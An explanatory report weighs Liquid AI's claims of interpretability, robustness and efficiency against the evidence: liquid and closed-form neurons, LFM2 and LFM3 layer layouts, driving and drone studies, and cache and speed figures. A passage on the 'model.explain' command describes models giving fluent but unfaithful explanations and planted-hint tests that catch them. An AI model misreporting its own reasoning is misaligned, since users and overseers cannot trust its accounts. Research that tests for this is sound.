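# Liquid AI's claims of interpretability, robustness and efficiency, and the evidence for them

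## The claims, and what the models are made of

Liquid AI, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds small language models, along with models for images and speech, mostly to run on phones, laptops and cars rather than in data centres. Four researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded it in 2023: Ramin Hasani, now chief executive, Mathias Lechner, now chief technology officer, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus. The name comes from liquid neural networks, very small networks that the founders had developed to steer cars and drones. Most chatbots use a design called the transformer. Liquid AI has said that its models are easier to understand than transformers, cope better when conditions change, and need less computing power and memory.

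A neural network is a large formula made of units called neurons, each of which combines several numbers into one. Training sets the formula's adjustable values, which are called parameters. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Every layer of a transformer has attention followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Attention lets the model use information from any earlier token, but the model has to store the keys and values of all of them in a KV cache, which grows with the text.

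### Three claims, 2023 to 2026

All three claims date from the company's launch on 6 December 2023. Liquid AI (2023) announced a framework "that leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency", and quoted the investor Stephen Pagliuca praising its "explainability as opposed to the black box of existing models". Hasani told TechCrunch that the company offered "more capital efficient, reliable, explainable and capable machine learning models", a remark that MIT News reprints.

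The first claim is that the models are white boxes, meaning that a person can inspect a model's workings and tie them to its outputs. Liquid AI repeated it for its first large models, the Liquid Foundation Models (LFM1) of 30 September 2024. In the launch post, *Liquid Foundation Models*, the company described the architectures as "under control" and said it could analyse their dynamics with classical signal-processing methods. An undated post from the same period, *Performance at every scale and in every domain*, advertised "Unparalleled transparency" and a command, model.explain, that would explain each output. In December 2025 Liquid AI still listed "Transparent and analyzable behavior" among the models' properties. On its current company page, it calls itself "efficiency-first" and asks its staff to prefer inspectable mechanisms to "black-box shortcuts", but it no longer describes the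 models as interpretable.

The meaning of robustness in Liquid AI's claims has changed over time. *From Liquid Neural Networks to Liquid Foundation Models*, the company's account of its own research, describes liquid networks as able to "stay adaptable and robust to changes even after training", which is a technical claim about inputs unlike the training data. A July 2025 press release (Liquid AI, 2025) credits the second generation, LFM2, with "better generalization", a vaguer claim. By 2026, in McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani was offering business customers "a lot more control, certainty, and reliability". A model can be reliable in that sense without being especially tolerant of unfamiliar inputs.

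The efficiency claim, by contrast, became easier to test. Liquid AI promised "near-constant inference time and memory complexity" for LFM1, meaning that a longer input should hardly slow the model's writing or add to its memory use. It has published the layouts of LFM2 and LFM3, so anyone can check what should make them fast.

### The liquid neuron

The original liquid network is the liquid time-constant network, or LTC, which Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced. Each neuron follows a differential equation, a rule for how fast its state is changing at every moment:

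dx/dt = −[w + f(x, I)] x + A f(x, I)

Here x is the neuron's state, I is the input, w is a fixed leak rate, A is a constant, and f is a small neural network whose output is positive. Regrouping the terms gives dx/dt = −wx + f·(A − x). The leak pulls the state towards zero, while the input pulls it towards A with a strength f that depends on the input and the current state. So f affects both the level at which the state settles and how quickly it gets there. If f stays fixed for a while, the state settles at A·f/(w + f), and the time constant, which measures how long it takes to settle, is 1/(w + f). With w = 1 per second, a weak input with f = 0.1 gives a time constant of about 0.9 seconds and a resting level near 0.09A. A strong input with f = 9 gives 0.1 seconds and 0.9A. "Liquid" originally referred to this input-dependent reaction speed.

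The form comes loosely from biology. Neurons in very small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* respond in smooth gradations instead of firing spikes, and a standard model of them has the same leak and input current. Hasani and colleagues also proved that the state and the time constant stay within fixed limits however large the input grows. This is a real but narrow kind of robustness, since the neuron's output can still be wrong within those limits.

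Running such a network is slow. Since f depends on x, no simple formula gives the state at a later time, and a program called a solver has to creep forward in small steps. Ordinary solvers did badly on this equation, so the team wrote one that computes

x(t + Δt) = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(w + f))

and repeats the step several times for every input.

The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, removed the solver. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, began with the simplest case, one neuron with one input and no connection back to itself. There f depends only on the input, and textbook methods solve the equation except for one integral, the running total of f over the whole history of the input. They replaced that total with the current value of f times the elapsed time, and added a correcting factor:

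x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A) · e^(−[w + f(I)]t) · f(−I) + A

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of the same paper, proved that the error never exceeds |x₀ − A|·e^(−wt). This limit starts at the full gap between the initial state and A, then shrinks exponentially. The derivation also adds a second w to the equation to make it symmetrical, which makes A the resting level whatever the input. When the team put the parameters of a trained 19-neuron driving network into the formula, the output tracked the solver's with a mean squared error of 0.006. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), Cantini and colleagues later found an exact solution.

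The CfC that people actually train is a further step away. The exponential made training stall, so Hasani and colleagues swapped it for a sigmoid, σ, a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1, and they replaced the constants with two more learned networks, g and h:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

Each update now blends two candidate states, and a gate that depends on the input and the elapsed time sets the proportions. One pass replaces the solver, and the authors measured speed-ups of one to five orders of magnitude over solver-based networks. The formula's shape still comes from the differential equation, but the computer no longer solves that equation. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) drops the idea of a time constant for CfCs that run in fixed time steps, and treats f simply as "an adaptive gating mechanism".

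The driving networks also had sparse wiring modeled on the worm's nervous system. Researchers call networks with this wiring neural circuit policies. *Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, a 2026 article, treats wiring, neuron dynamics and update method as separate design choices, so a result credited to "liquid networks" may be due to one or more of them.

### From LFM1 to LFM3

LFM1 came in three sizes, with 1.3, 3.1 and 40.3 billion parameters. Outsiders could learn little about how it worked. The launch post says the models' building blocks come from signal processing, numerical linear algebra and the study of dynamical systems, and it mentions some weight sharing between layers and "adaptive linear operators whose actions are determined by inputs". It gives no formulas or layer counts. In the same post, Liquid AI said it took an open-science approach, but it kept the weights closed to protect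 its lead.

Two months later its researchers published some of the theory. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, define a family of linear input-varying operators, in which the output for token i is a weighted sum over tokens j:

y_i = Σ_j T_ij(x) · x_j

The weights T depend on the input x, and members of the family differ in how the model computes T. If T_ij is a function of how well token i matches token j, the operator is attention. If T_ij = C_i · K_(i−j) · B_j, where K depends only on the distance between the tokens and C and B come from the input, it is a gated convolution. Various recurrent layers also fit. The family is useful for designing models, but the LFM1 description is less informative than it sounds, because attention in an ordinary transformer is also an adaptive linear operator whose action depends on the input.

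STAR is a method for searching that family. It writes each candidate architecture as a string of digits, trains and scores a population of them, picks parents in small tournaments, swaps segments between them, changes some digits at random and repeats the cycle. The scores were perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and quantities such as parameter count or cache size. Seven of the eight designs that Thomas and colleagues evolved for quality and cache size did at least as well as transformers and conventional hybrids, with smaller caches.

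With LFM2, in July 2025, the company released the weights, and in December it described the design in full. Most layers of an LFM2 model are gated short convolutions. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the operation in four steps, starting from h, the sequence of token vectors that enters the layer:

1. (B, C, h̃) = Linear(h). A learned matrix turns each token's vector into three new ones.
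2. y = B ⊙ h̃. The first gate, B, scales the content h̃ number by number.
3. z = Conv_k(y). Each channel of a token mixes with the same channel of its neighbours, using k learned weights. In LFM2 k is 3, so a token mixes with the two before it.
4. o = Linear_out(C ⊙ z). The second gate, C, scales the result, and another matrix produces the output.

The convolution weights stay the same for every text. Only B and C depend on the input, and they are applied by plain multiplication, without the sigmoid that keeps a CfC gate between 0 and 1. Each layer reaches back only two tokens, so ten such layers in a row can pass along information from at most 20 tokens back. The attention layers handle anything further away. They use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values.

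LFM2-1.2B has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. Its feed-forward blocks, normalisation and method of encoding word order are the same as in transformers such as Meta's Llama. In October 2026, Liquid AI added a third kind of layer, sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 256 tokens (*Introducing LFM3*, 2026).

| Model | Layers | Gated short convolution | Sliding-window attention | Global attention | Tokens per convolution |
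|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 16 | 10 | none | 6 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 22 | none | 8 | 3 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 24 | 18 | none | 6 | 3 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 24 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Attention layers of either kind now make up 11 of the 24 layers in LFM3-1.7B, or 46%, up from 38% in LFM2-1.2B, although the share of layers using the more compute-intensive global attention fell to a quarter. LFM3 also puts a sigmoid gate on each attention head, which can reduce the head's output to close to zero when it isn't useful.

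### How the search ended up with convolutions

Liquid AI chose short convolutions for LFM2 through a new architecture search. The candidates included CfC, the company's own closed-form liquid network, and Liquid-S4, a liquid version of a state-space model (a recurrent layer with linear dynamics, which makes it quick to train). They also included the state-space models S4, S5, Mamba and Mamba2, several kinds of linear attention, sliding-window attention, and the gated short convolution on its own.

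The company had stopped using STAR's scores by then, because low perplexity and a small cache predicted task performance and speed on a real device poorly. The new search trained each candidate, tested it on more than 50 internal evaluations, and timed it on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop with an AMD Ryzen processor. It discarded designs that exceeded the limits on delay or memory. Across sizes, the search repeatedly arrived at mostly gated short convolutions with a small minority of attention layers. Adding linear attention, state-space layers or further convolutions did not raise overall quality and usually made the model slower or larger on the device.

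Liquid AI thinks more elaborate hybrids get most of their benefit from the short convolutions they already contain. Lechner, in *Flipping the Script*, adds that removing the convolutions entirely caused a significant drop on some internal tests, while adding attention layers brought no meaningful gain and slowed the model down. Lechner also says the search "started from a strong Llama3-style transformer baseline" and evolved from there. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Hasani's account of the search as a way of removing human bias, and harder to reconcile with McKinsey's statement that the company "does not design transformer models", because a search that changes a transformer piece by piece may well end with something close to one.

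The result also reflects a focus on phones and laptops, where the main targets were ordinary processors handling one request at a time. When the company widened its tests for LFM3 to 14 combinations of device and software, including graphics chips, it selected sliding-window attention. CfC's absence from these models does not show that it is a bad network in general.

### Liquid in name only?

An obvious objection is that Liquid AI made its name with liquid neurons and considered them for its language models, but ended up with a simplified transformer whose less compute-intensive layers are convolutions. Those convolutions don't derive from liquid neurons either. The LFM2 report relates them to the short-range parts of other efficient sequence models, including Mamba and Hyena, a convolutional design whose inventors included early members of Liquid AI's team. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*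 uses only the weaker term "liquid-inspired".

In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*, the host, Nathan Labenz, remarked that the company had "gone neutral" on architecture. Hasani said in reply that the large models inherit input-dependent gating, which means that the input changes what the layer does. Hasani pointed out that Liquid-S4 brought this idea to state-space models about a year and a half before Mamba made it popular. Hasani thinks the rest of the liquid neuron is less suited to large networks. Small, specialised networks gain from built-in structure such as feedback and nested nonlinearities, but the larger networks get, "the more you want them to become less and less structured". A nonlinear recurrence also has to run step by step, so hardware that does many multiplications at once cannot speed it up much. The closed form removed the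 solver but not this problem, and Hasani puts the ceiling for CfC-style networks at perhaps one to ten million neurons.

The part about scale is persuasive, but it is also a concession, because it explains why the company left the liquid neuron behind. The part about gating is true, but it also applies to many other models. Attention depends on its input too, as Hasani says in the same interview, and LSTMs, recurrent networks from 1997, already had gates that the input controls. Kane's *The Liquid Neural Networks Story* reposts a text, apparently by Hasani, that puts every input-dependent recurrent, state-space and convolutional network under the LTC's "umbrella". By that definition Mamba is liquid, and a customer can learn nothing from the word about what Liquid AI sells. The company did claim less for the name in 2024, when it wrote that "Liquid" "pays homage to our roots".

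Lechner's test removed the convolutions whole, so it does not show how much the gates, B and C, contribute. Removing only the gates and keeping the convolutions would measure the effect of this inherited part of the design, but Lechner's post does not report such a test.

LFM2 and LFM3 share with liquid networks the gates that the input sets. They have no differential equation, no time constant that adapts, and no state that a neuron carries forward from the beginning of the sequence. They also have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, whereas a liquid network with 19 neurons is small enough to plot each neuron. The white-box and robustness claims came from the features that LFM2 and LFM3 lack, so experiments on the small networks are not enough to support those claims for the large ones. The efficiency claim is easier to support, because the short convolutions provide a separate mechanism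 for it. However, the memory use of LFM2-1.2B still grows with the length of the text, because its six global attention layers store keys and values for every token they have read.

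## Interpretability and robustness, from 19 neurons to billions of parameters

Liquid AI's white-box claim goes back to a study of a car that steered itself around a private test track. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) reported that 19 control neurons could keep the car in its lane, and that this small system was easier to interpret and more robust than much larger ones. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes the same study in more detail.

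### Reading 19 neurons

The system first reduces each camera frame to 32 numbers, using five convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image. A neural circuit policy (NCP) then turns these numbers into one output, the curvature of the path the car should follow. Within the NCP, interneurons receive the 32 numbers and pass signals to command neurons. The command neurons send signals to one another and to a motor neuron, which produces the output. A program chooses the connections at random within this layout, and training on recordings of human driving sets their strengths.

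The NCP's wiring plan seems to matter. On about five hours of recorded driving around Boston, the NCP had a mean squared error of 3.22, compared with 5.19 for 19 liquid neurons with fully random wiring and 5.18 for 19 with every possible connection. An LSTM with 64 neurons had an error of 3.17. The standard deviations were around 4 or 5, though, so these differences are only suggestive.

Hasani also gives the sizes of the controllers that later drove the car. The CT-RNN is an older continuous-time network without the liquid neuron's variable time constant.

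| Controller | Parameters in vision layers | Control neurons | Connections between neurons | Parameters in control part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |

The vision layers hold 98.7% of the NCP system's 80,485 parameters. The LSTM system has vision layers of the same design, so the whole NCP system is only 23% smaller than the LSTM system. Lechner and colleagues' description of "orders-of-magnitude larger" systems fits a fourth controller, a purely convolutional network with 5.1 million parameters.

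This limits what anyone can learn from the 19 neurons. If the vision layers mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, the control neurons would respond as they normally do to a bend. The error would be in the vision layers, which work like any other image network.

For the vision layers, Hasani used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. The method averages the filter outputs in each layer, then works back from the last layer to the first, enlarging each map and multiplying it by the one before. The NCP system's maps centred on the road near the horizon, while the LSTM system's mostly highlighted the roadsides. Hasani calls this the "causal structure" that each network had learned, which is a strong term for a map of filter activity. The NCP's vision layers also trained at one-twentieth of the other systems' learning rate, because that setting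 worked best for the NCP, and this difference alone could have changed what the filters detected.

The readings of single neurons are more specific to liquid networks. Hasani coloured a map of the track by each neuron's output to show where it was active. A second map showed how quickly the neuron reacted, a quantity that an LSTM doesn't have in this form. The motor neuron, for example, changed more smoothly in bends than on straight stretches. One principal component, a pattern of neurons rising and falling together, accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP's activity. In the other networks, it took two or three components to reach 90%.

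These maps make the controller easier to follow, but they only show correlations. A stronger test would be to switch a neuron off and check whether the steering changes as predicted. Hasani's thesis used such ablations on LSTMs. The 92% figure also fits poorly with the idea that every neuron has its own job, since it suggests that most neurons carry much the same signal.

In another experiment in the thesis, a wheeled robot had to park itself. The designers assigned one command neuron to each of six manoeuvres and wired the six to fire in order. They used a search only to set the connection strengths. The circuit is readable because they planned the neurons' roles, whereas the roles in the driving network emerged in training and had to be worked out afterwards.

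Hasani defines interpretability unusually broadly, to cover whether a system achieves causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. Under that definition, a network that handles noise well counts as more interpretable even if nobody can follow how it works. This may be one reason claims of interpretability and robustness have so often appeared together.

### Scoring readability

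Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tried to put numbers on readability. They recorded a trained controller at work and fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicted the neuron's output from known facts such as a pendulum's angle and speed. Each path through a tree is a rule, for instance "hanging to the left and swinging clockwise". A readable network, on their view, is one in which each rule belongs to one neuron. Their most useful score, the mutual information gap, measures this. Leaving out a correction for overlapping rules, it is

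gap = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z₁; P_k) − I(z₂; P_k)] / H(P_k)

Here K is the number of rules, and H(P_k) is the uncertainty about whether rule P_k applies. I(z; P_k) is how much neuron z's output reduces that uncertainty, and z₁ and z₂ are the neurons that reduce it the most and the second most. If the uncertainty about a rule is 1 bit, and z₁ reduces it by 0.8 bits and z₂ by 0.3, the gap for that rule is 0.5.

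Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of network on a pendulum, a simulated running animal and a driving simulator. They also counted the rules per neuron, the conditions per rule and the new symbols a reader would have to learn, because an earlier study with human readers had linked such counts to response time and satisfaction. The NCP had the largest gap on the running and driving tasks. In driving, its gap was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the LSTM. On the running task it had 3.9 rules per neuron, and every other network had at least 5.6. Some neurons had a recognisable function. One followed the phases of the running animal's stride, and another peaked when the animal was about to trip.

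However, the CfC, the closed-form liquid network, came last on five of the six driving measures and second to last on the sixth, the gap. If liquid dynamics made networks readable, the CfC should have benefited too. The NCP's sparse, layered wiring is a likelier explanation for its results. So is the choice of neurons, because Wang and colleagues examined only the command layer of the NCP but the whole recurrent state of the CfC. They give no spread for the driving scores, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking would change with another training run.

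The method has limits that matter for larger models. It analyzes one moment at a time, and people must list the relevant facts in advance. It also works on ordinary recurrent networks, where Wang and colleagues found similar strategies.

### Noise and unfamiliar places

To test robustness, Hasani's team added random noise to the camera images while each controller steered the car at a constant 4.5 metres per second. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.55 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The NCP kept the car on the road best as the noise increased. The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded driving from the same track (3.70, against 5.09 for the NCP) but performed worse than the NCP with noisy images on the road, so accuracy on clean data was a poor predictor of robustness here.

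The experiment was small, with two laps for each noise level according to the text of Hasani's thesis and three runs according to a caption. The CT-RNN, which isn't liquid, also got through the two spots that the thesis shows in detail, where the LSTM and the convolutional network left the road. Smoothing may be part of the explanation. Noise that changes with every frame tends to cancel out in a neuron that reacts slowly. For example, averaging nine frames with independent noise cuts the noise to a third.

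Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, ran a larger test with a harder kind of change. They trained networks on a human pilot's flights towards objects in a wood, then had each network fly a drone to a red camping chair about 10 metres away, both in the wood and in places that were not in the training data. A flight succeeded if, for 10 seconds, the drone held its position within 2 metres of the chair and kept the chair in the centre of its camera image. They tested each network 40 times in every place.

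| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Urban lawn | Urban patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patio was the hardest site, with other chairs in view, some of them red. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC reached the target in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. The CfC also completed 70% of its 20 flights along a chain of three chairs, compared with 30% for the LSTM.

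This is good evidence of the CfC's robustness. Chahine and colleagues also call this level of robustness "exclusive to liquid networks", but their table does not fully support that, because on the lawn the NCP succeeded 23 times and the LSTM 25. They also appear to have flown only one tuned model of each type. Forty flights show how reliable that model is, but another training run might produce a better or worse one.

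Their explanation is causality. The same group had already proved that the liquid equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, which has separate terms for outside influences and for the system's influence on itself. This form lets a network represent cause and effect but doesn't guarantee that training finds the right causes, and the flights are the only evidence that it did.

The drone study also shows that a saliency map can make a controller seem to understand a task that it fails. In some failed flights, the map showed that the LSTM's vision layers had clearly picked out the chair, but the drone flew away from it.

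The people who developed liquid networks have also done much of the follow-up work. Hasani and Rus co-wrote the driving, drone and disentanglement studies. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid controllers on simulated indoor flights and then flew them on a real drone outdoors. This extends the drone result, but Hasani and Rus took part in this study too, so it is not an independent replication.

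### What carries over to a language model

In *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), IST Austria's press release about the driving study, Hasani said that the team could identify the role of every cell, and that this degree of interpretability "is impossible for larger deep learning models". LFM2-1.2B has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the whole driving system. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*, a later paper on drone controllers, also attributes their readability to their small number of neurons.

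The language model lacks most of the conditions that made the driving network readable. The figures for LFM2-1.2B follow from the dimensions Liquid AI has published.

| Condition | Driving network | LFM2-1.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Few units | 19 control neurons | About 131,000 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks alone |
| Sparse wiring | 253 connections | 12.6 million weights in the first matrix of a single convolution layer |
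| Simple output | One number, the curvature of the path | A score for each of 65,536 possible tokens |
| Known facts to compare with | Position on the track, shape of the road | No agreed list |

The last row may describe the hardest problem to overcome. Hasani could colour a map of the track because a car has a position on it, and Wang and colleagues could fit trees because a pendulum has an angle. For language, nobody has a comparable list of variables that covers everything a sentence might be about.

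LFM2 has some sparse parts. In the convolution step, each channel has just three weights, so an engineer can work out exactly what the filter does, for example whether it averages neighbouring tokens or picks out differences between them. Liquid AI advertised this kind of signal-processing analysis for its first models. But knowing that a channel averages three tokens is not much use without knowing what the channel represents, which is hard to tell because the matrices on either side mix all 2,048 channels. In most layers, the larger LFM2-8B-A1B uses only 4 of the 32 expert blocks for each token, which saves computation, but each expert is densely connected.

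The design may have one advantage for researchers. Because the convolutions have a short reach, a researcher tracing how LFM2-1.2B used a name from the previous page would have to examine 192 attention heads, instead of 512 if all 16 layers used the same kind of attention. That would narrow the search, but the researcher would still have to work out what the heads do.

Researchers can study large models with general tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a layer's activity. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning. Outsiders can use both on LFM2 because its weights are public. But both also work on transformers, so using them successfully on an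 LFM would not make it any more of a white box than a transformer. Interpretability was not a goal of the architecture search.

The robustness results are no easier to transfer to language models. The causal argument depends on the liquid differential equation, which LFM2 doesn't have. The smoothing that helps against camera noise relies on a signal that changes gradually over time. Text tokens have an order but no time between them, and one word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Hasani also argued that a short memory helps in lane keeping, because a driver doesn't need images from more than a few seconds ago and a network that remembers more may pick up false patterns. A language model, however, often needs information from many pages back.

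In the drone study, the temporal convolutional network, which processes a sequence by convolving over time, did worst at every site. It uses convolutions, as LFM2 does, but lacks LFM2's gates and attention layers, so this result isn't evidence that LFM2 is fragile. Chahine and colleagues also left transformers out of their comparison. They acknowledge that very large models generalise impressively to new tasks, but they argue for liquid networks partly on the grounds that a drone cannot carry such a model.

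A direct test would be to train an LFM and a transformer of the same size on the same text, then measure how much worse each performs on material unlike its training data, such as an unfamiliar dialect or badly scanned documents. High scores on ordinary benchmarks can't replace this comparison, as the LSTM's results on the test track showed.

### The "model.explain" command

Liquid AI's most specific interpretability claim for its large models is that a "model.explain" command would make the model explain "all the axes it used to generate its output", step by step. In the post describing the command, the company did not define an axis, name a method or report a test. The command might do very different things, such as scoring how much each word of the prompt affected the answer, analysing the model's internal activity, or just asking the model to describe its own reasoning.

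If the command asks the model to describe how it reached an answer, the description can be fluent but wrong. A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another, and it has learned from explanations that people found convincing. Ordinary training does not check the explanation against the computation that produced the answer. Some of the explanation may still be accurate, because the attention layers give the model access to stored keys and values from its earlier answer.

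Researchers can test for this with a planted hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C and justifies the choice without mentioning the note, its explanation has left out the actual reason for the change. Researchers can also alter a key step in the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. They can test scores for individual words by deleting the highest-ranked words, which should change the answer more than deleting words at random.

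## Speed and memory

A language model first processes the prompt, many tokens at once (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). Short convolutions reduce the work in both stages.

An attention layer makes about 8.4 million comparisons per head to read a 4,096-token prompt. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples that number but only doubles the work of a short convolution.

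To write each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights and the whole KV cache from memory, so a smaller cache leaves less to fetch. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) note in the Liquid AI paper *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* that fetching is generally the bottleneck when a device handles one request at a time.

### How much the cache holds

Each of the six attention layers in LFM2-1.2B stores a key and a value for 8 groups of heads, with 64 numbers in each. At 16-bit precision a number takes 2 bytes, so every token adds

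6 layers × 2 × 8 groups × 64 numbers × 2 bytes = 12,288 bytes, or 12 KiB

At the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, the cache reaches 384 MiB. With attention in all 16 layers, the same model would need 32 KiB per token, or 1 GiB at that limit. A convolution layer keeps vectors for only the last two tokens, which take 8 KiB, so all ten convolution layers need 80 KiB however long the text gets.

The design therefore cuts the cache by almost two thirds, but the cache still grows linearly. That does not match the "near-constant" time and memory that Liquid AI promised in 2024 for an earlier generation, LFM1. Without LFM1's layer counts, nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for it.

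How much the growth matters depends on the size of the weights. Stored at about 4 bits each, the weights of LFM2-1.2B take roughly 0.7 GB, and a full cache adds more than half that amount. LFM2.5-2.6B accepts longer texts, and KikoCis's *LFM2.5 2.6B GGUF* puts its cache at about 2.1 GB for 128,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 2.0 GB that Hugging Face's *LFM2.5-2.6B* gives for the weights in a 4-bit version for Apple computers.

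The cache accounts for little of the memory used by a much larger model, LFM2-24B-A2B. This mixture-of-experts model stores 24 billion parameters but uses about 2 billion for each token. It has attention in 10 of its 40 layers, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2 24B A2B MLX 8bit*. One user ran it on an Apple M5 computer and submitted the results to oMLX's *LFM2-24B-A2B*, a page of community benchmarks.

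| Tokens in context | Reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 625.8 | 71.3 | 13.0 |
| 4K | 603.2 | 72.2 | 13.1 |
| 8K | 614.2 | 65.6 | 13.1 |
| 16K | 583.7 | 59.6 | 13.3 |
| 32K | 523.3 | 47.6 | 13.6 |

Memory use rose by less than 5%, so "near-constant" would be a fair description of it. Writing speed fell by a third.

### The company's phone and laptop tests

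For the LFM2 report, Liquid AI timed its models and their rivals on the processors of a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone and a laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370. It ran all of them in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program, with 4-bit weights and one request at a time. In each test the models read a prompt and wrote 100 tokens. These are the speeds in tokens per second with 4K prompts:

| Model | Phone, reading | Phone, writing | Laptop, reading | Laptop, writing |
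|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 222 | 55.5 | 2,302 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 130 | 37.8 | 1,890 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98 | 26.9 | 1,491 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 295 | 67.1 | 3,809 | 99.3 |

On the phone, reading the prompt accounts for most of the wait. LFM2-1.2B takes about 18 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and 2 seconds to write 100. Llama takes about 32 seconds to read and 3 to write the same amounts, and Gemma takes about 14 and 1.5.

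Llama-3.2-1B is the most useful comparison for judging LFM2's design, because it is close to the all-attention version of LFM2-1.2B in the cache calculation. It has 16 layers, all with attention, and the same number and size of key-value groups. When the prompt grows from 1K to 4K tokens, the phone takes 3.7 milliseconds longer to write each token with LFM2 and 8.1 milliseconds longer with Llama. For reading, the increases are 1.5 and 3.3 milliseconds. Llama's slowdown is about 2.2 times as large in both cases, and it has 2.7 times as many attention layers. This is good evidence that the saving comes from using fewer attention layers, as Liquid AI says.

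LFM2's speed advantage is small for short prompts. On the laptop with a 1K prompt, LFM2-1.2B generates text only 2% faster than Llama (99.7 tokens per second against 97.3) and processes the prompt slightly more slowly (2,784 against 2,912).

### "2x faster" and "200 percent higher"

Liquid AI made two different speed claims when it released LFM2 in July 2025. In its launch post, *Introducing LFM2*, the company said the model was twice as fast as Qwen3 on ordinary processors. In its press release, it claimed "200 percent higher throughput" than Qwen3, Gemma 3n and every other model of the kind then available, which literally means three times as fast. "200 percent" was probably a careless way of writing "2x", because the company also wrote the launch post's "3x" gain in training efficiency as "300 percent" in the press release.

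The claim of doubled speed is accurate for Qwen3-1.7B, the rival it names. With 4K prompts on the phone, LFM2-1.2B processes the prompt 2.3 times as fast and generates text 2.1 times as fast. But Qwen3-1.7B has 47% more parameters, and a larger model has more weights to fetch. If speed falls in proportion to size, the lead over a model of equal size would be about 1.5 times for processing and 1.4 for generation, near its lead over Llama of 1.7 and 1.5 times. Liquid AI chose the larger Qwen because the two models give answers of similar quality. That is a reasonable comparison for buyers, but it is weaker evidence about the architecture.

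Liquid AI's later figures contradict its claim about every other model. On the phone, LFM2-1.2B processes prompts at 75% of Gemma-3-1B's speed and generates text at 83%. On the laptop, Gemma is faster in all four tests, including those with 1K prompts. Gemma-3-1B was already available in July, and Liquid AI had included it in the launch post's table of accuracy scores. The December figures come from a newer phone than the one used for the launch, so the gap in July may have been somewhat different. In the technical report, the company more cautiously claims speeds of "up to 2×" those of similarly sized models and calls Gemma-3-1B the fastest rival in its class.

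Gemma is a transformer, but 22 of its 26 layers use a sliding window that covers only the last 512 tokens. The other four cover all the preceding text, and each stores one key and one value per token, of 256 numbers each. Based on these dimensions, which Google has published, the cache grows by 4 KiB per token, a third of the rate for LFM2-1.2B. The windows add a fixed 11 MiB. At 32,768 tokens, Gemma's cache holds 139 MiB, compared with 384 MiB for LFM2-1.2B. Its writing speed on the phone hardly changes between 1K and 4K prompts (67.5 and 67.1 tokens per second).

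*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a larger example, an open model for mathematics and web search in which 27 of the 32 attention layers have a window of 128 tokens. This cuts the cache from 128 KiB to 20 KiB per token, or from 32 GiB to 5 GiB at 256K tokens. So short convolutions are one of several ways to get a small cache, and a well-designed transformer can have a smaller cache than LFM2.

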